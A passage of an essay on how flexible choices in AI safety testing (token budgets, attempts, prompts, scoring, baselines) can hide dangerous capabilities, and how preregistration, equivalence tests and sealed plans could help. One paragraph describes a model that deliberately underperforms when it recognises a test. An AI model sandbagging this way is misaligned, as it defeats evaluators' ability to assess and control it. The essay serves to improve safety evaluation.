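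In a registered report, somebody other than the researcher agrees to the criterion for success before anyone knows whom it will favour. This is particularly useful when the result is likely to be disputed. Syed and Frankenhuis give the example of replications, where researchers often disagree about whether an experiment succeeded because there are several reasonable ways to decide. Once the results are in, each side can choose the definition that supports its view. If a reviewer had approved the definition of success for the retracted paper on rigour beforehand, there would have been no doubt about when the team chose it. An outside evaluator could likewise approve the criterion for a company's AI safety test before the test is run.

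The agreement limits flexible analysis only if the plan is specific, and some registered reports are so vague that readers cannot tell exactly which hypotheses the researchers meant to test. If a reviewer approves a plan to measure "memory performance", the psychologist can still choose the measure later, and the journal's approval may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Editors also have to enforce the plan. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a study of brain-recording research in which only 15 of 92 published papers kept fully to their plans, though the study counted registered reports and ordinary preregistrations together.

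Readers can check for these problems only if they can see the plan the journal approved. When Tom Hardwicke and John Ioannidis surveyed the format in 2018, only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted it required authors to make the approved plan public. *Cortex* had left this requirement out of its original policy, and other journals had copied the omission. By early 2022, 87% of the journals with published policies either printed the plan or required authors to release it by the time the journal accepted the final paper.

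## How the same flexibility enters tests of AI systems

A company that tests an AI model for a dangerous ability has to make as many choices as the psychologist with the nap data, and most of them can reasonably be made in more than one way. Suppose a company tests whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks by giving it 100 hacking tasks, and will treat the model as dangerous if it solves at least half. Even with that numerical threshold, the company still has at least eight choices to make.

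| Choice | Option that makes the model look less capable | Option that makes it look more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale, which refuses some requests | A version that the company has trained to follow any instruction |
| Elicitation effort | A low limit on how much text the model can read and write | A limit a hundred times higher |
| Prompts | The testers' first draft | Instructions that the testers have refined on practice tasks |
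| Tools | None | Software for writing and running code |
| Number of attempts | One | Ten, with success on any of them counting |
| Scoring rule | Credit only for a complete attack | Credit for each step |
| Excluded tasks | Tasks the model may have seen in training | Tasks on which the software crashed |
| Human baseline | The best of several experts | The average adult |

### How far each choice can move a score

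A model's name does not always identify the version tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to break into. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so AISI, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, asks companies for a "helpful only" version as well as the one they plan to release.

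McFadyen and colleagues at AISI measured the effect of elicitation effort by changing how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model could use on each task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on a small set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers stopped too early.

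Larger budgets do not always help. They added only 0.3 points on one set of software engineering tasks, where the usual limit was already high. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hardly improved on a set of hacking tasks with a much larger budget, apparently because it used the extra tokens unproductively. Testers can't know in advance whether a larger budget will help, so they have to try several.

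The number of attempts alone can decide a test's result. In the AISI experiments, average scores across five sets of tasks rose by 6 to 17 points when models could submit more answers after their first and a correct answer at any stage counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, models averaged 42% when they spent their whole budget on one long attempt and 61% when they divided it among ten shorter ones. With a threshold of 50%, the average would be below it in the first case and above it in the second.

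Both figures are correct. Someone attacking a computer system can often see whether an attack has worked and keep trying until one does. A novice following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may have no way to tell which of ten answers is correct. The right number of attempts therefore depends on whom the company is worried about, and a threshold that doesn't specify the number leaves the company free to choose it later.

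The wording of a prompt can raise or lower a model's score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had six models review their answers in several steps and varied only the wording of the instructions. Telling the models to look hard for bias lowered their accuracy on a test of social bias by 2 to 22 points. Most of the loss came on questions whose passage contained the answer, where the models more often replied that it could not be determined. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 19 points.

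Testers can change a score by excluding tasks, without changing the model or the test. If the model in the cyberattack example solves 55 of the 100 tasks, and the testers remove 11 of those 55 because solutions have appeared online, its score falls to 44 out of 89, or 49.4%. Testers have a good reason to remove such tasks, since the model may have memorised the solutions. But they are more likely to look for leaked solutions if the score is higher than they hoped.

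The choice of human baseline can change how good a model's score looks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, compares models with the best human attempt at each task, after paying experts to study the field for up to sixteen hours. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The comparison also depends on how the human scores are summarised. If four experts score 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, a model that scores 55% beats their average of 45% but not the best of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, asks companies to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualifications they had. It also asks companies to justify any summary other than the average, unless they summarise the model's results in the same way.

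Companies' published frameworks specify few of these details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer fairly high marks for tying its elicitation effort to the resources that real attackers would have. But the developer's framework doesn't specify those resources or how much computing power the company would use for further training before a test.

### Why the error runs the other way

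Because a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, the flexibility that gives scientists false positives tends to give developers false negatives.

The reversal also changes the effect of careless work. A psychologist who recruits too few volunteers or measures memory badly will usually find nothing, and then has to search through the data to get a publishable result. A company that writes poor prompts, sets a low token limit and allows only one attempt will also usually find nothing, but that is the result it wanted, so it doesn't have to search for a favourable analysis.

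Testing schedules can add to the problem. AISI describes a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first, and slower tests, including work by human experts, follow if the first results are worrying. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it means that testers may recheck only the alarming scores. AISI treats it as an open question how often the quick tests miss something that the slower ones would have found.

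Developers usually gain more from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities than from a high one, so choices made late in a test are more likely to lower the score than to raise it. But some people have reasons to want a high score. A company may be glad to advertise one on ordinary programming tasks that require much the same skills as hacking, and outside researchers may gain attention by discovering a danger. Late choices can also lead to a more cautious result, as when OpenAI's further tests of Astra moved its assessment towards caution.

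### A 50% threshold and five analyses

Suppose the model in the cyberattack example has a true score of 55%, meaning that it would solve 55% of a very large number of similar tasks. It should therefore cross the 50% threshold. With only 100 tasks, however, its measured score will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.05, or about 5 percentage points.

The threshold is about one standard deviation below the true score, and a normally distributed score falls that low about 16% of the time. One honest analysis will therefore miss the danger in roughly one test out of six. When we count whole tasks, the figure is 13% if a score of exactly 50 crosses the threshold and 18% if it does not.

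Now suppose the company has five equally defensible analyses and reports the lowest score. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 = 0.58.

The company will conclude that the model is below the threshold 58% of the time, although the model is above it.

This can happen without anyone deliberately picking the lowest of five scores. The company might run one analysis and accept the result if it is below 50%. If it is above, the staff look for a fault, find something they could reasonably have done differently, and run the test again. If they are willing to repeat the test up to four times, the chance of ending with a score below the threshold is again 58%. Each correction may be a good one, but the company would not have looked for faults if the score had been low.

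The five analyses would be independent only if each used a fresh set of tasks. Testers usually reanalyse the same answers or rerun the same tasks, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the lowest falls below the threshold drops from 58% to 41%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 30%. If the five scores are always identical, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single score.

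A larger test reduces this problem. With 400 tasks, a single analysis falls below the threshold 2% of the time, and the lowest of five independent analyses does so 11% of the time. The company could instead report the highest of the five scores, but then a model with a true score of 45% would appear to cross the threshold in 58% of 100-task tests.

These calculations assume that all five analyses measure the same true score and differ only by luck, but many of the choices in the AISI experiments shifted average scores by ten points or more. If the model would solve 55% of tasks with several attempts but only 45% with one, a single-attempt test will put it below the threshold 84% of the time with 100 tasks and 98% of the time with 400. A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it also makes the result of a poorly chosen method look more convincing.

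### A preregistered study of safety scores

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and *Safety Under Scaffolding* is an attempt to show how it could work. The study tests whether a model's safety scores change when developers build it into a scaffold, a larger system that controls how the model receives a task and what happens to its answers.

Gringras tested six models available in February 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The models answered questions that measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps with a few simple tools, and another had a second copy of the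 model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave them to separate copies of the model and combined the results.

Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical analysis and the scoring rules before collecting the data. The plan set a margin of two percentage points, within which a difference would count as too small to matter. A program scored 81% of the answers by comparing the model's multiple-choice selection with the correct one. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the rest. Gringras kept this judge blind by removing traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model.

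After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly and about 75% of the time with either of the first two scaffolds, a difference within the registered margin. With map-reduce, they did so 68.6% of the time. These averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

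Map-reduce probably did not simply make the models less safe. The copies that worked on parts of a question usually did not see the multiple-choice options. When Gringras gave them the options on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, four of five models regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama, regained nothing. In a separate experiment, the models avoided sycophancy 34% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 53% when they answered the same questions in their own words. Because the two formats also needed different scoring methods, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap came from the models' behaviour.

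The strongest evidence about flexible analysis comes from a mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of using the AI judge specified in the registered plan. When Gringras went back to the judge, four of five exploratory findings changed. An apparent 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared. A 14.2-point fall in DeepSeek's results on borderline requests became a 3.6-point rise. The share of sub-tasks that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%, and a distinction between three types of safety behaviour held only for clear-cut requests. The fifth finding, that map-reduce made models refuse fewer harmless requests, barely changed.

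The keyword rule mostly exaggerated effects, so it would have suited a researcher who wanted to report one. A company that wanted to find no effect could choose a rule that understates them. Even the routine choice of how to treat unreadable answers reversed one result. When Gringras counted them as unsafe, the step-by-step scaffold lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points, but when they were left out, the scaffold raised it by 0.6 points.

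Gringras also ran a specification curve, which showed that a few of these choices did not change the main finding. Its 18 analyses combined different sets of tests and models with the two ways of treating unreadable answers, and map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all of them. In a wider set of 384 analyses, 256 included map-reduce, and it lowered safety in 249 of those. The original plan listed 29 kinds of choice and called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses, so the curves cover only part of it.

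A specification curve also can't reveal an error that all its analyses share. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolds, the scoring program was supposed to find the letter of each answer. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the program read the word "I" as the answer. Gringras found the error by reading the models' replies, and fixing it shrank the gap between two scaffolds from 48 points to 15.

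The study has weaknesses, most of which Gringras discloses. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the software used to test it. Excluding Opus's results reduces the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding holds. More importantly, the study did not test dangerous abilities such as hacking or weapons knowledge. It shows that scoring choices can reverse findings on safety tests that are fairly easy to score, and tests that require more judgement may well be more vulnerable. The AISI experiments are closer to the tests used to decide whether a model is dangerous, and they also found large effects, though from token limits and repeated attempts.

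### What zero failures can show

Some safety tests look for rare failures instead of measuring an average score. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Even if they never succeed, which is the best possible result, the model may still sometimes fail.

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

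p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. Zero failures in 520 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.57%. If the true rate were any higher, testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A model at that limit would still give about 57 harmful answers to every 10,000 such requests.

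The same calculation applies to dangerous abilities. McFadyen and colleagues let each model try most tasks five times under the same conditions. A model that fails all five times could still have a 45% chance of succeeding on each attempt, by the same 95% standard. (The exact formula is necessary here, since 3/n is accurate only for larger numbers.)

Kaur does not dismiss clean results, but how much they show depends on the failure rate of concern. Suppose the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. If the worrying rate is 1%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the acceptable rate by about 14. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts in 59% of tests, and it would take 2,995 prompts to bring that below 5%. For a worrying rate of one in 100,000, even doubling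 the odds in favour of the acceptable rate would take more than 138,000 prompts.

These figures assume that each prompt is a separate test, but testers often write many variations on a few ideas. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones, which raises the upper limit to about 1.1%. Correlation makes a clean result less reassuring here, although it reduced the damage when the company could choose the lowest of five scores.

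Testers also have to decide what to count. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which said that four of 328 test prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The report did not say how many of those were harmful, although users would care most about that rate because they receive individual responses.

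A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Suppose a team of experts could draw out a dangerous ability from 90% of the models that have it, but would mistakenly report it in 10% of those that don't. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model lacks the ability are nine times higher. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would provide when the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. The numbers are only illustrative, and a company could not know its team's success rate without trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability. Kaur says companies often build such models but almost never report how well their tests detect the ability in them.

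### What a plan can and cannot cure

Preregistration can prevent many of these problems. Before testing its model, the company could specify which version it will test, how many attempts the model gets and which tasks it may exclude. It could also commit to a single analysis, so that it would not respond to a high score by looking for another analysis that gives a lower one. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, how testers will choose the prompts and how the results will affect the decision.

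Elicitation is harder to fix in advance, because testers often can't tell which prompts work best until they have used the model. As a compromise, AISI writes and reviews a plan before it gets access to a model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring, elicitation methods and expected form of the results, but not the final prompts and settings. AISI also keeps the tasks for refining prompts separate from those for the final test, so that testers don't overestimate the model by practising on the test itself. Testers could still underestimate the model if they stop refining their prompts too soon. The plan could require a minimum amount of effort, but testers can't be sure in advance that it will be enough.

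Preregistering a test also doesn't make it a good test. Gringras registered a set of questions meant to measure sycophancy, realised that it tested factual knowledge about AI, then added a proper sycophancy test and disclosed the change. Following the original plan exactly would have meant measuring the wrong thing. A company could also register a weak test because it expects its model to pass. Kaur therefore treats independent evaluation as a separate reform, in which outsiders check whether the test is good enough to support the company's claim.

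Unrepresentative tasks are a related problem. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used red-team tests with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Prompts meant to imitate attackers should differ from ordinary questions, so this doesn't prove that the tests are poor. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Unless we have some reason to think that a test resembles real use, we can't use zero failures on it to put a limit on how often the model will fail elsewhere.

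The most difficult case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might deliberately do badly on hacking tasks during the test but solve them once it is in use. The company could follow a registered plan exactly and still record a low score. Trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability might not reveal the problem, because that model may not hide what it can do.

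## What a preregistered AI safety test would contain

Suppose a company runs an uplift trial to find out whether its new model would help novices make a biological weapon. It gives people with little laboratory experience a harmless task that requires similar skills. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model. The company then compares how many in each group succeed.

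Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the advantage a model gives in such a trial "harmful capability uplift". They argue that researchers who measure it should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. They consider preregistration essential because the results can influence whether a company releases a model.

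### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and the company decides that the smallest increase that matters is 15 percentage points, to 35%. If the model has exactly this effect and the company recruits only 25 people per group, it would find no statistically significant difference in 67% of trials. A company that treats such a result as proof of safety would usually miss the danger, and it could make a reassuring result more likely by recruiting fewer people.

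Several published trials have this weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues list one in which people using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another had ten people per group and also found no significant difference.

For results like these, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. The company sets the size of that effect, called the margin, before the trial. If d is the difference between the two groups' success rates and SE is its standard error, the company can conclude that the model is below a margin of 15 points only if

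d + 1.645 × SE < 0.15

With n people per group and success rates of p₁ and p₂, the standard error is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

The left side of the inequality is the largest true increase that is reasonably compatible with the data. If the true increase is 15 points, the model will pass only 5% of the time. The usual version, TOST (two one-sided tests), also checks for a large effect in the other direction. A safety trial can leave that half out, because a model that makes novices less successful is not a concern.

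The table compares the two approaches, using the normal approximation and a one-sided 5% level.

| People per group | Model that adds 15 points shows "no significant difference" | Same model passes the equivalence test | Harmless model passes the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 5% | 37% |
| 50 | 48% | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 22% | 5% | 84% |
| 200 | 4% | 5% | 98% |

With an equivalence test, a small trial lowers the company's chance of passing, because noisy data make even a harmless model hard to clear. The test also fails many models just below the margin. With 200 people per group, a model that adds 10 points passes only 31% of the time. But the test does not protect against weak elicitation. If the company does a poor job of teaching people to use the model, d itself falls, and the model is more likely to pass.

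### The plan

A registered plan for this trial might read as follows.

| Part | Registered wording |
|---|---|
| Participants | We will recruit 400 people with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience and assign half of them to each group at random. |
| Model | We will test one named version, which we have trained not to refuse requests, and we will not update it during the trial. |
| Comparison group | This group can use the internet but no AI model. |
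| Elicitation budget | Specialists will spend 200 hours preparing prompts and tools. Participants will practise with them for two days and can then use the model as much as they like. |
| Scoring | A participant succeeds if the finished sample meets a fixed laboratory standard. The people who measure the samples will not know which group they came from. |
| Missing data | We will analyse the results twice, once counting everyone who drops out as a failure and once leaving them out. |
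| Difficulty check | The trial is inconclusive if fewer than 10% of the comparison group succeed. |
| Smallest increase that matters | 15 percentage points |
| Action if the model passes | If both analyses rule out an increase of 15 points, we will release the model with our ordinary safeguards. |
| Action otherwise | We will put our stronger safeguards in place before release. This includes the case where the trial is inconclusive. |

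The company needs 154 people per group for a 95% chance of clearing a harmless model. It recruits 200 to keep that chance if one person in six drops out.

Counting dropouts as failures is cautious in a drug trial, because it usually makes the drug look less effective, but in a safety trial it makes the model look less dangerous. If a sixth of each group leaves, an increase of 15 points among those who stay becomes 12.5 points overall. Excluding dropouts can also mislead, for instance if the model encourages weaker participants to continue. The plan therefore requires the model to pass under both methods.

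Under the last row, an unclear result counts against the company. The company could ask to repeat the trial, but a dangerous model would then have two 5% chances of passing, or nearly 10% in all. A repeat would therefore need a stricter cut-off, as well as new participants.

Statistics cannot supply the margin, which depends on how much harm one success could do and how many people might try. Experts will disagree about both. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, U, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it, and give a U of 5 or more as an example of an effect that matters. In this trial, U could reach 5 only if every novice with the model succeeded. A ratio makes more sense for tasks that people rarely manage unaided, but it is unstable when successes are so rare. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning of a new capability, but if nobody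 in the comparison group succeeds, one lucky success in the group with the model is enough to produce it.

The elicitation budget is the hardest part to get right. Vaccaro and colleagues want plans to cover whatever is most likely to increase uplift, including participants' experience with the model, the tools around it, its computing power and further training. The 200 hours in the table are a guess at what a serious attacker might put in, and an outside reviewer could reasonably ask for more.

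### A real trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial much like this one. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest had only the internet. The team registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before the analysts knew who was in which group.

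The team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the model group (5.2%) did so. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. They designed the trial to detect a benefit rather than to rule one out, and whether their data support the conclusion depends on what counts as substantial. The data exclude a fivefold increase, so the models would pass with a U of 5, but the data do not exclude a doubling. In absolute terms, the data exclude an increase of more than about seven percentage points, so the models would appear to pass with a 15-point margin. But the tasks were so hard that even tripling the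 success rate would have added only 13 points, so the trial would have been inconclusive under the difficulty check in the plan above.

The results also show why a plan should say how to treat dropouts. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had chosen the full group for their main analysis, so they could not pick whichever result they preferred.

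They did have to change other parts of the plan. On the second day they relaxed the rule for moving on to later tasks, and after the trial they lowered the standard for one task because participants had too little material to meet it. They also replaced their main statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They disclosed all these changes. Blinding protected the trial where the original plan was wrong, because they made every change before they knew which group had done better.

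Participants also gained access to a new OpenAI model in the seventh week and a new Anthropic model in the last week, so the result does not describe any single model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the company may have a newer model by the time the result is ready. Hong and colleagues, for example, published their results six months after the trial ended.

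Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using automated tests to predict uplift for minor new model versions, and running another human trial when the prediction crosses a registered limit. This would save time, but reliable predictions require data from many past trials. Only five of the nine public studies they list report a ratio.

Some researchers think formal tests are the wrong priority. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, argues that future work should focus on how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance. Hong and colleagues' exploratory analysis partly supports this view. It found that the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which the main result did not reveal. Such findings can help a company design safeguards, but the company still needs a rule for deciding whether the model requires them.

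### Amazon's criteria

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that tied its results to action. The 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Amazon compared plans written with and without the model, and also asked some people to revise their unaided plans with the model's help.

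Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological results met these criteria. Amazon then trained the model to resist radiological requests, updated its content filters and tested again, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

Setting criteria and requiring a retest are good practice, but Amazon's rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the model is dangerous. Each extra condition makes a false negative more likely. Amazon also applied the Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for running many tests, which lowers a 5% significance level to 0.5% when there are ten tests. In the trial with 100 people per group, that would raise the chance of missing a 15-point increase from 22% to 57%. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections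 can hide real risks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the same 0.5% level for any new causal claim. That level is sensible for a claim that AI helps students but risky for a test of dangerous abilities.

An equivalence test can cover several outcomes without a correction for multiple comparisons if the model has to pass on all of them. A model that exceeds the margin on any outcome has at most a 5% chance of passing on that outcome, so its chance of passing on all of them is also at most 5%.

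### What published standards ask for

Two recent proposals ask evaluators to register a plan. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators choose their goals, methods and analysis in the first three, then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data. At the end they document any deviations from the plan. The fifth phase is a weak point because evaluators explore the data and "adjust the analysis plan" before running the planned analysis. A company could follow the protocol and still choose its analysis after seeing the results, although it would have to disclose the change.

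*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments with AI models as participants. Researchers register the exact model version, every prompt word for word, the settings, the limits on computing and retries, and how they will treat refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse depending on the version. Disclosing earlier attempts is especially useful for safety tests, because a company could otherwise try fifteen prompts and register the one that makes its model look least capable.

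Other standards focus on reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks a company to state what results would have contradicted its conclusions and whether it registered them in advance. A company that registered nothing could still comply by saying so. STREAM covers automated benchmarks, not trials with novices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration in its reporting framework but leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries.

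Government guidance is voluntary and narrower. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March. The draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the NIST draft for tests of AI agents. Its own best-practice document excludes the interpretation of results, so that document does not help a company decide which result should count as crossing a threshold.

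*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a larger role for outsiders, with four levels of audit that range from a check of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification designed to catch active deception. It also recommends registering test protocols before anyone knows the results. A company would find it harder to change its plan unnoticed if an auditor already had a copy.

Few evaluators have taken up these ideas. Reuel and colleagues applied their scheme to about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Academic practice is not much further ahead. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that the preregistration workshops NeurIPS held in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes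 that machine-learning conferences do not require preregistration even for randomised trials, and that the NeurIPS checklist for authors doesn't mention it.

### Registering a test for the next model

Automated tests, unlike trials with novices, are inexpensive enough to repeat until the answer looks right. A researcher can try a hundred prompts on an existing model in an afternoon and register the best one as if it were the first one tried. To avoid this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released.

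Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by acting as an unscrupulous researcher. In one task, AI models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so presumably AI wrote none of them. In the other task, models judged on which of two consecutive days a person had eaten fewer calories, and the correct answer was the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or to choose the second day at least 53% of the time.

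On the next model released, 17 of 23 hacks failed in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 failed in the calorie task (73%). Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. In the calorie task, the protocol detected real effects about as often as a second test on the same model would have. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited two weeks on average for a new model.

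The result for the calorie task is close to what chance would produce. If a model tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs, it would choose the second day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. A lucky success would then fail to recur 69% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. The protocol is still useful because p-hacking often succeeds by luck, but this task provides little evidence that it stops hacks that don't depend on luck.

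A company could register a weak test and expect it to stay weak, because a low token limit or a single attempt that makes its current model look less capable would probably do the same to the next one. The company also has access to its next model long before the public does, so for the protocol to work, it would have to register the test before its own staff began testing that model.

### Sealed plans

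Publishing a full plan for a biological trial could itself be dangerous, since the plan would describe which skills a weapon-maker needs and how to measure progress. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, points out that leaving out hazardous studies may not solve the problem, because readers could notice the gap and work out what was missing. Readers might also guess that a company had found something if it registered a study and then withheld the results. A company can reduce both risks by registering the same broad set of tests for every model, so that an entry reveals little about what the company suspects or has found.

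A company can also prove when it wrote a plan without showing the plan to anyone. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. The company publishes the string before the test, and an independent time-stamping service signs it with the date. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. The file should include some random text, because an outsider might otherwise identify a short plan by hashing likely versions of it.

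A matching string proves that the file existed on a certain date, but it doesn't show that the plan was sound or that the company followed it. The company could deposit five plans with different margins and reveal only the one that its model passed. A third party that holds the plans can prevent this by accepting only one plan per test.

Vaccaro and colleagues want government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute to take on this role. The institute would keep plans in a registry with restricted access, and independent reviewers would assess the methods before data collection began. As with a registered report, someone outside the company could object to a weak margin in time to change it. After the test, the company could follow STREAM by giving sensitive details to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the published report. The company could publish the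 margin, sample size and planned actions from the start, and seal only the tasks, prompts and scoring key.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to train its model to refuse or fail the exact test tasks, which would lower the score without removing the underlying ability. Amazon's retest shows how this could happen even in good faith, because the company had trained its model against the weaknesses that the first trial exposed. Such a retest is convincing only if it includes scenarios that the training did not target. NIST has started an evaluation programme that withholds test data from developers, initially for models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

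A developer that runs its own test could register a large pool of tasks and select from it at random. Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups using NIST's public source of random numbers, and registered in advance the times at which they would read it. The developer could choose tasks the same way, with the reading scheduled for after it finishes training the model. It would know what kinds of task to expect, but not which ones would count until it was too late to train for them.

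## How developers' thresholds and tests have been rewritten

A frontier safety framework is less exact than a registered plan for a single trial, but it is dated and public, so outsiders can compare one version with the next, much as Goldacre's group compared trial papers with their protocols. The companies say they will revise their frameworks. METR lists periodic updating among the elements the frameworks share, and Anthropic calls its policy a "living document".

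Scientists can legitimately rewrite a plan before they collect any data. That standard is hard to apply to a developer's safety framework, because the framework covers a series of models, and the company has nearly always seen how its latest models performed before revising it. More useful tests are whether the company changed a rule that was about to constrain it, and whether readers can tell what the old rule would have required.

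### Anthropic's first rewrite

Anthropic has published the fullest record of its changes. Its policy ends with a change log that gives reasons for most of them. The policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) also has the earlier versions, several with marked-up copies that show the edits.

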